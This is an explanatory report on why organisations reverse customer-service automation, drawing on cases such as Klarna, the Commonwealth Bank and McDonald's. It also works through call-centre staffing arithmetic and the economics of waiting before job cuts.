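# What automation rollbacks reveal about judging AI deployment readiness

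## What an automation rollback is, and what it means to judge readiness

An automation rollback happens when an organisation automates a task and then restores the human work, or cancels job cuts it had planned because of the automation. The technology may stay in use. Many recent cases come from customer service and clerical work, where companies and public agencies have introduced phone menus, chatbots and, more recently, AI systems that can act on a customer's account. In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that an AI "voice bot" would replace 45 customer service jobs. A month later, it told Information Age, an Australian technology news site, that the roles "were not redundant".

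Each such case involves a judgement about deployment readiness, which is whether a system and the organisation around it can take over specified work at an acceptable level of quality, cost and risk. A rollback sometimes proves that this judgement was wrong. But news coverage uses one label for quite different events, some of which provide little evidence about the technology.

### Five events under one label

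The label is "AI boomerang". Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*, an Associated Press article, put two companies side by side under it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again after relying on a chatbot. Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools fell short, while still crediting AI with part of its quality gains. Promoting an engineer is not the same as rehiring one. At least five events need separating:

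1. The organisation withdraws the technology, and people take the work back.
2. It restores staff and keeps the technology, as Ford did.
3. It drops a planned cut, as the Commonwealth Bank did.
4. It ends a trial before cutting any job.
5. It hires people to do the old work under new job titles, or in another country.

Withdrawing a system comes closest to a judgment on the technology, but even then the reason may be cost. When staff return and the system stays, the system may be working well, and the employer may have misjudged how many people the rest of the work needed. A dropped job cut can have the same cause. The Commonwealth Bank blamed its own assessment of the roles and did not mention the bot's performance. Although the bank dropped the cut, ITPro, a technology news site, wrote that it "cut 45 jobs" before rescinding the redundancies. Dropping a cut also doesn't guarantee that every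 job survives. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, the bank continued to offer a payment to affected staff who preferred to leave.

Rehiring under other titles is the hardest event to see from outside, because an outsider who compared staff lists by job title would see one job vanish and an apparently unrelated one appear. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI would rehire for similar functions "under different job titles". *Predictions 2026*, from its competitor Forrester, forecast that half of AI-attributed layoffs would be quietly reversed, with the jobs returning offshore or at lower wages. An outsider can just as easily see a rollback where there was none. Information Age noted that the Commonwealth Bank had hired more than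 100 software engineers in India after firing hundreds of Australian workers, but did not say that AI had done the work in between, so the case is ordinary offshoring and should not count as a rollback.

Other cases are trials, such as McDonald's test of an IBM system that took spoken orders at drive-throughs, which began in 2021 and which the company ended in June 2024. The system had run in only a little over 100 restaurants. A company memo quoted by The Washington Times (2024) described a test with a stated goal, a review at the end, and a date by which every restaurant would switch the system off. Morris (2024), in *McDonald’s just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead*, presented the end of the test as a reversal, though.

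An ended trial of this kind can mean that the readiness process worked. The company limits its exposure, keeps people who can still do the job, tests the technology and acts on the result. Had McDonald's first cut staff across the chain, the same result would have cost far more. In this case, though, outsiders cannot tell whether the technology missed a standard or the two companies stopped agreeing on terms, because McDonald's declined to comment on the system's accuracy and IBM defended it, according to ABC News' *McDonald's is ending its test run of AI-powered drive-thrus with IBM*. Still, counting ended trials as failures will make the companies that test first look worse than the ones that don't.

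### Readiness as a forecast

Calling a system ready means predicting how it will perform on future work, in a particular place, with particular people. An accuracy score covers only part of that. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that being right on 80% of cases does not by itself make an AI system ready or unready. Readiness depends on whether people can find the wrong 20% and how much effort that takes.

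Suppose a system is 80% accurate, so it gets 200 of 1,000 cases wrong, and staff have time to check the 300 cases where it reports low confidence. If 160 of the errors are among those 300 cases, checking them raises the combined accuracy of the system and staff to 96%, assuming the staff make no mistakes. If the errors are instead spread evenly across all 1,000 cases, the same checks catch about 60 of them, and the combined accuracy is 86%.

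Chatrath and colleagues turn this into a procedure. An oversight policy, π, is a rule for when a person steps in. R(π) is the share of cases that the system and the people together handle successfully, and C(π) is the average cost of a case, including the people's time. For a required reliability Y, the procedure is to pick the policy with the lowest C(π) among those where R(π) ≥ Y, freeze it, and test it on cases that weren't used to choose it. If no policy reaches Y, the system does not qualify for that work at that standard.

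They tried this on 750 clinical audits, in which an AI system reads a patient's record and answers a question about it. Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. Although GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate, it needed human review of 39.2% of cases to reach a modest target of 76%, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6%.

The forecast also depends on how finely someone divides the work. In *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management*, Li and Ye (2026) rated tasks in financial-services IT on a four-level scale by suitability for an AI system. Software architecture design alone comprised seven tasks that spanned all four levels, so a single rating would have hidden both the easy parts and the impossible ones. In a pilot, the system completed 95% of the tasks at the most suitable level without help, about 70% at the next and about 40% at the third,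 so a forecast for the whole job based on the first group would have greatly overestimated what the system could do.

Forecasts most easily leave out the organisation using the system. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, moved its national phone line to a new platform with more automation in August 2024. In July 2025 the average time to answer a call fell to 7.5 minutes, from 13.3 minutes in June. SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, reports that the agency also began assigning about 1,000 local office staff a day to the phones that July. Another agency that bought the same platform would need a similar number of extra staff to expect the same waiting times.

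### Three decisions that need different evidence

Deployment is better treated as three decisions than as the single act organisations often describe, because evidence for one decision does not carry over to the next.

Switching the system on requires evidence that it can do the task under realistic conditions. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) offers a checklist for this. The organisation writes down acceptance criteria for correctness, safety and compliance. It then runs complete tasks in a staging environment, a close copy of the live one, and checks both the final output and every record the system changed. Because the same request can produce different behaviour on different runs, the criteria should cover results across many runs rather than one.

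Before letting the system act without review, an organisation needs to know which errors it makes, how much harm they do, and whether anything flags them in time. Huo and colleagues ask organisations to sort the system's decisions by whether a person reviews them beforehand, afterwards, or not at all. A service desk might let a system change a delivery date without review but require a person to approve a large refund.

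Removing the people who could take the work back requires different evidence. The organisation has to estimate how many contacts will arrive over the coming months, how many the system will finish, how long the others will take, and how fast it could hire and train replacements. Software tests do not provide these estimates. Huo and colleagues call for rollback procedures, but their checklist has no item on who would do the work after a rollback. This decision also affects the other two, because a manager can switch a system off or bring back review within days while trained staff remain, but has little option to do either once they have gone.

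An organisation can adopt AI without cutting staff. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, modelled a firm that chooses its channels, staffing and rules for transferring customers at the same time. In some of their numerical examples, the firm adds a chatbot without reducing staff, employees spend longer on each customer, and service improves. This seems to match practice. Only 20% of the 321 service leaders whom Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had reduced staff because of AI, and most reported steady headcount while serving more customers.

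Organizations can also make these decisions without evidence. The IRS, the US tax agency, made its live chat service for tax debts permanent in June 2025. It had never assessed how well the service worked or whether it reduced phone calls, according to *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). By July, a government-wide staff reduction unrelated to the chat service's results had cut the number of staff answering chats from 159 to 127.

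### How a contact reaches a person, and what gets counted

A call to a large organisation usually starts with interactive voice response (IVR), an automated phone menu that answers, sorts or completes calls. On the Social Security line, a caller can use the menu to request a replacement Medicare card, check a claim, ask a chatbot that covers 74 common questions, or ask for an employee. If the expected wait exceeds five minutes, the system offers to call back. About 25 million calls ended without service in the 2025 financial year. KFF Health News described one caller, John McGing, who wanted to know how to prevent overpayments to his son. The bot gave stock answers to questions he hadn't asked, pressing keys did nothing, and he reached an employee only when the bot malfunctioned.

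Online chat works similarly. On Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, a rule-based chatbot used to sort customers' problems and pass the unsolved ones to workers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 Taobao began using software to pick out standardised problems, then under 10% of chats, for an AI system supervised by a named worker. People handle all other chats.

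Four measures describe how well such a path works.

The containment rate is the share of contacts that end without reaching a person, whether or not the problem was solved. Managers like it because it looks like work saved, but hanging up also raises the rate, as it would have in McGing's case. Automation on the Social Security line handled about 300,000 calls a month in the 2024 financial year and almost 2.9 million a month in 2025, though until April 2025 the agency's IVR count tallied automated responses, not calls. It is much less clear whether those callers got what they needed. The agency reports that 87% of survey respondents had their issue resolved on first contact, but it offers that survey only to callers who spoke with an employee. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, has objected to this kind of measurement there, arguing that reaching a person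 or a bot is not the same as getting an issue resolved.

Repeat contact corrects for some of this. It counts customers who come back about the same problem within a set period, seven days for Wang and colleagues. If a bot ends 60 of 100 contacts and 20 of those customers return and insist on a person, staff have to handle 60 conversations, not the 40 expected from the containment rate. The measure needs a comparison, however. In the Taobao data, 43% of chats led to a repeat contact, and people had handled the great majority of those chats.

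Escalation is the handover of a case from the automated system to a person. On Taobao, it starts when software detects a problem the AI system can't handle, when software detects an annoyed customer, or when the supervising worker steps in unprompted. Dada and colleagues distinguish warm transfers, in which the first handler passes on the context, from cold ones, in which the customer starts again. Customers in their survey preferred warm transfers even when these meant a longer wait, but chatbots typically can't provide them.

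People are left with the residual work, which consists of the cases the system never took and the ones it failed to finish. These cases are therefore often longer and harder than the average case was before automation.

### What an AI agent adds to a chatbot

An AI agent can answer questions like a chatbot, but it also carries out several steps and acts on records or accounts. Older automation could do some of that. For example, since June 2022 an IRS voice bot has let callers who verify their identity set up a payment plan. Such a bot follows steps that someone planned in advance, whereas an agent decides on the steps as it goes. The Taobao system uses a large language model to interpret each customer message, decide what to do next and do it.

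This makes readiness harder to judge. Huo and colleagues note that an agent can fail silently, and that a wrong decision at step 7 of a long task may become visible only at step 50. Small error rates also add up. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time, independently and with no chance to recover, would finish a 40-step task without a mistake only about 67% of the time. A customer may question bad information from a chatbot, but an agent's mistake can leave a wrong entry in an account that no one is checking. Staff who used to open those accounts every day might have caught the error.

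### What was knowable beforehand

Evidence on rollbacks comes from staffing theory, company cases, audits and court records, older reversals of phone menus and offshoring, employer surveys, field experiments, and laboratory tests of agents. These sources differ greatly in reliability, and hindsight colours most accounts from companies, unions and reporters. The question for each source is therefore what the decision-makers knew, or could have found out, before they launched the system or let the staff go. Such a fact is a pre-deployment signal, but only a comparison with deployments that lasted can show whether it predicts anything.

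## Why staffing forecasts go wrong when part of the work is automated

A manager who plans to cut staff after automating some of their work has to forecast how much work will remain. Call-centre planners have had good tools for this for about a century, so someone could often correct a bad forecast before launch. The remaining work depends on how long the automated calls were and how many of those callers ring back, so managers can go wrong by assuming that a bot that takes 40% of the calls will let them cut about 40% of the staff.

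### From calls to staff

Planners start with the offered load, which is the number of contacts per hour multiplied by the average handling time in hours. Take an invented call centre that receives 600 calls an hour, each lasting 6 minutes, or 0.1 hours. Its load is 60, meaning that 60 hours of work arrive every hour. Sixty employees could just keep up if calls came at perfectly even intervals. Real calls bunch together, so the centre needs a margin, and the square-root staffing rule sets its size:

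staff = load + b × √load

A higher b means shorter waits and more idle time. With b = 1, the centre needs 60 + 7.7 staff, which rounds up to 68. About one caller in five then has to wait, and those callers wait 45 seconds on average.

*Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 research survey by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, traces the rule to the Copenhagen Telephone Company, which was using versions of it in 1913. In tests the survey cites, the rule rarely missed the best staffing level by more than one person. But *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (2014) ties this accuracy to cases where the planner knows how fast calls will arrive. The rule's margin covers random bunching of calls around a correct forecast, but it is far too small to make up for a badly wrong one.

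### How 26 posts become four

Now a bot handles 40% of the calls, or 240 an hour, without passing them to an agent. The naive forecast multiplies the other 360 calls by the old average of 6 minutes. That gives a load of 36, which requires 42 agents, 26 fewer than before.

Suppose, though, that the contained calls were the short ones, at 3 minutes each. The bot then removes 12 hours of work per hour instead of 24. The load is 48, the centre needs 55 staff, and the remaining calls average 8 minutes. If a quarter of the contained callers, 60 an hour, also ring back and take up 8 minutes of an employee's time, they add 8 hours of work. That brings the load to 56 and the staff needed to 64, a saving of only four posts.

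A bot may well take the short calls first. Dada and colleagues interviewed managers and engineers at BlackBeltHelp, which runs customer service for universities, and learned that the company trains chatbots on the most frequent questions first and adds complex ones gradually. Calls about frequent questions are probably shorter than average. The number of callers who will ring back is harder to predict before a trial.

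A manager can check the length of calls before buying anything, because the phone system already records it. Gans and colleagues explained in 2003 that moving calls to an automated menu changes the average handling time as well as the number of calls, and that staffing calculations should include both changes. They also observed that many centres relied on historical averages instead of forecasting handling times in detail. Relying on these averages does little harm while the mix of calls stays the same, but using them after a bot takes the easy calls produces the naive forecast.

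The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In each row below, the bot contains 240 of the 600 calls, and each repeat call takes 8 minutes.

| Length of contained calls | Contained callers who ring back | Load | Staff needed | Posts saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | None | 36 | 42 | 26 |
| 6 minutes | 25% | 44 | 51 | 17 |
| 3 minutes | None | 48 | 55 | 13 |
| 3 minutes | 25% | 56 | 64 | 4 |
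| 3 minutes | 40% | 60.8 | 69 | −1 |
| 9 minutes | 25% | 32 | 38 | 30 |

Each contained call saves agents the length of that call, minus the chance of a repeat call times the repeat call's length. For the 3-minute calls, with a 25% chance of an 8-minute repeat call, the saving is 3 − 0.25 × 8, or one minute. If more than 37.5% of those callers call back, the bot creates more work for agents than it removes.

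The bot achieves the large saving when it takes calls of at least average length and solves nearly all of them. With 9-minute calls, the saving exceeds the naive forecast even though a quarter of the callers return. A bot that recites opening hours cannot save that much, but an AI agent that completes a long account change might, so it would be wrong to conclude that forecasts always overstate the savings.

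A similar shortcut is to convert a bot's talking time into jobs. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent in the primary care call centres of WellSpan, a US health system. The agent talked to patients for an average of 850 hours a week, which the paper equates to the work of 28 full-time specialists. That figure does not measure how much work employees were spared, since an employee might have finished the same calls faster, and some patients might never have got through to one. Better evidence of a gain is that the centres went from serving half of WellSpan's primary care practices to all of them without adding staff. WellSpan had been short of staff, so it could use the extra capacity without cutting anyone.

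### When callers try again

Suppose the manager believes the naive forecast and cuts the staff to 42. Each hour, 420 calls now need an employee, including 60 from callers the bot failed to help. At 8 minutes a call, 42 employees can handle 315 calls an hour. The queue grows until 105 callers an hour give up for good.

Suppose 420 people call each hour and a quarter of them, 105, hang up before anyone answers. If none of them call back, the phone log shows 420 calls an hour. But many people redial, and Ding, Remerova and colleagues (2013) built a model that includes redialing in *Fluid Approximation of a Call Center Model with Redials and Reconnects*. If 80% of those who hang up try again, only one hang-up in five removes a caller, so it takes 525 hang-ups an hour to lose the same 105 people. With the 315 answered calls, the log now shows 840 calls an hour, twice as many as before, although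 no more people have a problem.

Callers who reached an employee may also ring again. In the same model, if a share q of all served callers do so, the load is multiplied by 1/(1 − q). If a quarter of the invented centre's returning callers ring again each time, their 60 calls become 80, and the saving falls from four posts to one.

Missouri's food aid call centre is a real case of the redial loop, though it did not involve an automation rollback. The state required applicants to complete an interview, usually by ringing the centre. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, a US district court found that congestion there had violated applicants' right to due process. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) fitted a queueing model to data from the court documents. On average, 54.5% of calls never reached an employee, and one plaintiff had dialled ten times in three days. Federal guidance refers agencies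 to a standard formula, Erlang-A, which assumes that people who hang up won't call again, so that abandoned calls reduce a centre's load. Abandoned calls increased the load in Missouri because callers redialled, so the formula recommended too few staff.

This feedback is strongest where people have no alternative. Someone who needs food aid will keep calling, but a shopper may buy elsewhere, so the company loses a sale instead of getting another call. Calls to the Commonwealth Bank reportedly rose after it launched its voice bot, which would fit this pattern but could have other causes.

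Daw and colleagues found that call volume in Missouri depended on volume one to two days earlier and seven to nine days earlier, probably because caseworkers had asked applicants for more documents. A trial that measures savings after one week would miss many of the returning callers.

### Work that an organisation makes for itself

John Seddon, a British management consultant, coined the term failure demand for contacts caused by an organisation's failure to do something or to do it right. In *NI 14 (‘Avoidable Contact’)*, Seddon (2009) traces the idea to three days in the mid-1980s spent listening to calls at Dec Direct, which sold computer equipment by phone. About half the calls concerned poor service, such as a wrong item, a confusing bill or a part that did not fit.

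Seddon puts failure demand at 20% to 60% of all demand in financial services and as much as 80% or 90% in local councils and police forces. These numbers deserve caution because Seddon sells advice based on the idea and does not explain how he arrived at them. What counts as failure demand is also open to interpretation. When one county council reported a rate of 15%, Seddon decided that its managers had misclassified their calls. *Understanding Customer Retrials in Call Centers* provides firmer support for the underlying mechanism. It used call-by-call records from one centre to estimate why customers ring again, and found that better service and faster answers both reduced repeat calls.

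Seddon argues that when managers hold employees to a target handling time, employees close problems without solving them, and the problems come back. Setting a bot a target containment rate can lead to the same result, because the bot can meet it by ending conversations.

Seddon's argument also raises doubts about bots that work well. If half of a shop's callers want to know where their late parcel is, a bot may answer them all correctly, and the shop may need far fewer agents. Delivering parcels on time would reduce the need for agents too, and would save the customers' time and the cost of the bot. In Seddon's view, these calls aren't worth having even if they are answered well. If a company automates the answers, its managers may also stop hearing the complaints and so not learn that deliveries are late.

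Failure demand is a weaker guide when customers get in touch for reasons other than a company's failures. Customers will contact a company to place orders or change their address however well it performs, and a bot that completes those requests creates no further work.

### Harder work for the people who stay

In the invented call centre, the average length of the remaining calls rose from 6 to 8 minutes only because the short ones were gone. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to expect that the remaining work also becomes harder. Bainbridge, a psychologist, studied people who supervise industrial plants and also drew examples from aircraft cockpits.

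Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support. The operator must also take over when something goes wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. But skills fade without practice, and so does the operator's sense of what is going on. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this. Even a motivated person cannot keep watching for rare events such as faults for more than about half an hour.

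The number of staff needed is sensitive to call length. If the remaining calls and the repeat calls take 9 minutes instead of 8, the load is 63 and the centre needs 71 staff, three more than before it had a bot. Calls could take a minute longer because customers are angry, because employees have to read what the bot has already tried, or because employees no longer get the easy calls that gave them a rest.

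Some of Bainbridge's argument transfers poorly to call centres. A plant operator may wait months for an emergency, whereas an employee who gets only the difficult calls practises on them all day and may improve. Fading skills are a bigger worry for people who mostly approve an AI agent's decisions, and for a company that may need staff to take back work they have stopped doing. Bainbridge observed that operators at the time still relied on skills they had learned from manual control, which later generations would lack. A call centre has the same problem if its recruits used to learn on the simple calls that are now automated.

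The experiments that Bainbridge cites also had mixed results. In one, people performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people controlling a single thing did better without automation, but an autopilot helped in a complex cockpit simulator. Automation may therefore help most where staff are overloaded, as they were at WellSpan.

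### Small gains and linked tasks

Economists have also asked why automation sometimes removes many jobs from an economy while adding little output. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes two opposing effects. Machines displace workers from some tasks, but they also make production cheaper, which raises the demand for labour in other tasks. A "brilliant" technology raises that demand enough to make up for the displacement. The danger to jobs comes from "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough for a company to adopt and barely better than the workers they replace.

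The bot that saved four posts could be one of these so-so systems. If it costs as much as three employees, the company saves the cost of one post and four people lose their jobs. If 30% of contained callers ring back instead of 25%, the centre needs 66 staff, the bot saves only two posts, and the company loses money. A so-so system is close enough to break-even that an ordinary forecasting error can make it unprofitable. This is an inference from Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, which is meant to explain the demand for labour and does not cover companies that misjudge what a technology will save.

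*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models work as a set of tasks that depend on each other. (This is the economist Joshua Gans, not Noah Gans, who co-wrote the call-centre survey.) The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, because one bad component can ruin an otherwise excellent product. In the model, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, and workers who hand one task to a machine spend the time they save on the others.

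Suppose that solving a customer's problem takes four steps, and an employee gets each one right 90% of the time. The employee solves the problem in 0.9⁴, or 66%, of cases. A bot then takes over one step and gets it right only 80% of the time. If the employee uses the spare time to do the other steps more carefully and reaches 95% on each, overall success rises to 69%, even though the bot is worse at its step than the employee was. If the employer instead uses the spare time to cut staff, the other steps stay at 90% and overall success falls to 58%. A company that kept all its staff during a trial would therefore measure 69% success, then see it drop to 58% after cutting staff.

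Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks are linked in this way, common measures of how "exposed" a job is to automation overstate job losses, because they add up the tasks one by one. Less comfortingly for employees, automating one task in their model changes the return to automating the next, so companies may suddenly automate several tasks together even when the technology improves smoothly. A company whose early chatbot saved almost nothing should therefore not assume that an agent able to handle the whole contact will also save little.

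This applies more within a single customer's problem than across a call centre. A balance enquiry and a disputed charge are usually separate calls, so a bot that handles the enquiry badly does not make the dispute harder to handle. When tasks are this separate, adding them up gives a roughly correct staffing forecast.

### The value of waiting before a cut

An organisation that is unsure of its forecast can cut staff at once, or it can run the bot for a few months with the staff in place and measure how much work is left for them. The second option means paying people the organisation may not need, but it is worth the cost because a cut is hard to reverse.

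Let p be the probability that the cut will fail, and L the loss if it does, including severance pay, recruitment and lost customers. Let s be the monthly saving if the cut works, and m the number of months it takes to find out. A company that waits gives up the saving for m months, but only in the case where the cut would have worked, so the expected cost is (1 − p)sm. It avoids an expected loss of pL. Waiting therefore pays when

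pL > (1 − p)sm

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a staffing cut will fail, a failed cut costs as much as a year of savings (L = 12s), and three months are enough to find out whether it will fail. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 3.6s (0.3 × 12s) and gives up 2.1s in expected savings (0.7 × 3s), for an expected gain of one and a half months of savings. With the same loss and delay, the company should wait whenever the chance of failure is above 20%.

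Changing any one of the numbers can make an immediate cut the right choice:

- With a 10% chance of failure, waiting avoids 1.2s and costs 2.7s. A company that has already run the same system on the same kind of calls at another site may be in this position.
- If a failed cut costs only three months of savings, waiting avoids 0.9s and costs 2.1s. This could be true where an outside call centre can take the overflow the next day.
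- If it takes a year to learn the answer, waiting avoids 3.6s and costs 8.4s.

The formula also assumes that waiting for a trial shows whether the cuts will fail. If the trial would expose only half of the cuts that will fail, it avoids 1.8s but still costs 2.1s, which is worse than running no trial. A trial limited to the easiest questions or to the first week can easily miss that many. *Learning When to Automate* (2026) treats the problem as continuous learning, in which a company adjusts how much work to give the chatbot and the staff as it finds out how well each performs. The company can do this only while it still has the staff.

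The loss L is often large in call centres because replacing people takes time. Gans and colleagues put hiring and training at two or three months, and sometimes much longer. The invented centre that cut to 42 staff when it needed 64 would be 22 people short for that whole period, and redials would lengthen its queues. Its recruits would also have to start on the 8-minute calls, because the bot would still handle the easy ones.

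While waiting for the answer, a manager can reduce the payroll without dismissing anyone by not replacing staff who leave. The same survey found that in many call centres more than half the staff leave each year. At a rate of 50%, a centre with 68 employees loses nearly three a month, so a hiring freeze could cut four posts within two months. But a freeze can also cut too many posts. By the end of the third month eight would be empty, twice as many as this centre can spare, and refilling them would take another two or three months.

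## Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank: two reversals in customer service

Klarna stopped hiring and expected its customer service workforce to shrink, while the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced redundancies within about two months of introducing a voice bot. Both companies changed course on staffing in 2025 but kept the technology. Nearly all the evidence comes from the two companies, a union in dispute with the bank, or reporters quoting one side, so it matters who produced each figure.

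### Klarna's figures from 2024 to 2026

On 27 February 2024, Klarna published results for an AI assistant that it had built with OpenAI and launched a month earlier. Klarna had counted 2.3 million conversations with the assistant, two-thirds of its customer service chats, according to the press release in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. It also compared the assistant with earlier service or with its human agents, reporting that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and satisfaction scores were "on par". Finally, Klarna estimated that the assistant did work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents and, as Fortune (2024) reported, that it would improve the company's finances by $40 million.

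Klarna had also frozen hiring. TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* notes that the 700 agents are unrelated to the 700 employees Klarna laid off in 2022. Sumability's *Klarna's AI Assistant Handles 2.3M Customer Chats, Cutting Work of 700 Employees*, a brief news digest and so a weak source, adds that Klarna expected its customer service staff to fall from 3,000 to 2,300.

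Most of these people probably worked for contractors. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company still outsourced the work of thousands of service staff, according to the trade news site CX Dive. In a workforce of 2,300 to 3,000, "thousands" must be the majority. A company can shrink a contracted workforce by ordering fewer hours, without dismissing its own employees. CX Dive writes that Klarna "laid off workers" during this period, but doesn't give a number or say who employed them.

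In the same Bloomberg interview, Siemiatkowski made the admission that made Klarna's reversal famous. He said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna now wanted customers always to have the option of speaking to a person. Partly to replace its outsourced workers, it began a pilot in which people would work remotely and choose their own hours, an arrangement Siemiatkowski compared to Uber. It sought to recruit students, professionals and entrepreneurs.

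The assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries. A spokesperson told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82% since launch and that repeat issues were down 25%. These look like the figures Klarna published one month after launch. The drop from 11 minutes to 2 was 82%, and the 25% is identical. Performance may have stayed exactly level for 15 months, but it seems more likely that the company was still quoting its first measurement.

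In November 2025, Siemiatkowski told investors that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). The latest published figure seems to be "more than 850" for early 2026, from an analyst's summary, Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. This is probably the same estimate rounded. Klarna (2026) reported more than 120 million users and a 27% rise in revenue for the second quarter. In November 2026 it opened a waiting list for a personal assistant on WhatsApp and iMessage, which Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) presents as a way to hand over everyday chores. The launch of this new product provides no evidence about how well the customer service assistant works.

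### How much work the assistant took over

If the digest's staff numbers are right, Klarna expected to lose 700 of 3,000 posts, or 23%, with its system handling two-thirds of the chats. If it had assumed that two-thirds of the chats made up two-thirds of the work, it would have expected to lose 2,000, so that assumption probably did not cause whatever went wrong in 2024. Some of the gap between the two figures must come from work that agents do outside chat, and the rest would fit a system that took the short, easy conversations first.

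The rise from 700 agents to 853 is also weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. It is a 22% increase, but Klarna's active users grew 32% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. If each user contacts the company about as often as before, a system that handles a constant share of inquiries will do the work of more agents every year without improving.

Klarna's accounts are consistent with a real saving, but they can't confirm the claimed $60 million. The company spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier. It also had many more customers to serve, and spending per active user fell from about 49 cents to 44 cents, or roughly 10%. However, the reported figure includes operations as well as customer service, and costs per customer often fall as a company grows. Wayt, in *Klarna's AI Savings*, had earlier read the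 accounts for the first nine months of 2024 as some evidence that AI was reducing costs.

The period covered by the $60 million is also unclear. The figure comes to about $70,000 for each of the 853 agents, which seems high for one year of a contractor's time and more plausible for the 21 months since launch. If it does cover those 21 months, the annual saving would be closer to $34 million.

### Rollback or a human option?

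The recruits Klarna described to CX Dive were new people in a new kind of job, although *Information Age* and other outlets described the company as having rehired staff it had replaced. Klarna hoped the recruits would take over from contractors, so the number of people answering customers may not have risen. Human agents had also never disappeared. HubSpot's *What Klarna's AI Assistant Accomplished*, a software vendor's account of the 2024 launch, noted that customers could still reach them.

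Klarna reversed its hiring policy and the weight it gave to cost, but it kept its automation. The system still handled two-thirds of inquiries while the number of users grew, so it was handling more work after the "reversal" than before. The case for calling this a rollback is that Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, said quality had fallen, promised customers access to a person and started recruiting. Those steps are better described as restoring a human option alongside a growing system, so a count of failed deployments should exclude Klarna or list it separately.

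It is also unclear how widely Klarna has restored human support. ITPro described Siemiatkowski's plan as a choice between basic AI support and a premium service with people, and Sacra describes human help as a "VIP treatment" tier. Reserving people for premium customers would be a different policy from promising that anyone can reach a person. Sacra suggests that flexible staffing would let Klarna add people when demand peaks without rebuilding a large permanent workforce, which would make sense under either policy.

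### What Klarna could have known

Klarna had better evidence than many companies because it measured satisfaction and repeat inquiries as well as speed. Its evidence was weaker in how long it measured and whom it compared.

One month is a short time to observe repeat contacts, because Klarna's customers often pay weeks after they buy. Someone who asks the assistant about a returned pair of shoes may not learn until the next bill that the shop never recorded the return. That conversation would count as a success in the first month's data. Klarna could have waited a full billing cycle before publishing a repeat rate, or reported the rate separately for customers whose first contact was long enough ago for a problem to have appeared.

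The satisfaction comparison has a different problem, which is that the assistant and the human agents were probably answering different questions. Suppose that human agents satisfy 90% of customers with simple problems and 75% of those with hard ones, and that after the launch two-thirds of the cases left to them are hard. Their average is 80%. An assistant that handles only simple problems and satisfies 80% of those customers is then "on par" with the human agents, even though they would score 10 points higher on the same cases. Klarna could have checked for this by sending a random sample of simple chats to human agents and comparing the scores.

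Reading a sample of the harder conversations would also have helped. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and an assistant that could not handle nuanced questions. Transcripts would have shown these problems from the first week. It is less clear that anyone at Klarna had a reason to slow down and read them. *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, praised a support product that the team had shipped "in record time".

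This doesn't prove that Klarna should have kept hiring in 2024. A hiring freeze is easier to undo than a mass layoff, and Klarna did undo it for at least some roles. But the company could have tracked quality on difficult cases during the freeze, which would probably have exposed the problem in less than the 15 months it took to admit it.

### The Commonwealth Bank's three and a half weeks

The Commonwealth Bank's voice bot answered incoming calls, identified the reason for the call and passed the caller to a suitable specialist. The bank said the bot also handled simple queries automatically. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank staff, said the bot launched in June 2025, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*.

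On 29 July, the bank confirmed to Reuters (2025) that it was cutting 45 jobs as it moved some tasks to AI. The union counted 90 cuts in total but did not blame the other 45 on the voice bot. The Finance Sector Union's *Voice bot to replace CBA jobs* mentions that these included some messaging specialists, a role the bank also had in India. The bank told iTnews that it would look for other positions for affected staff and had about 220 open frontline roles in retail banking.

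The bank justified the 45 job cuts by saying that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union asked for the evidence and took the matter to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union's *We're disputing CBA's anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work* complained that the bank would not back up the figure, hand over its health and safety risk assessment, or explain how it had chosen which roles to cut. Members told the union that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

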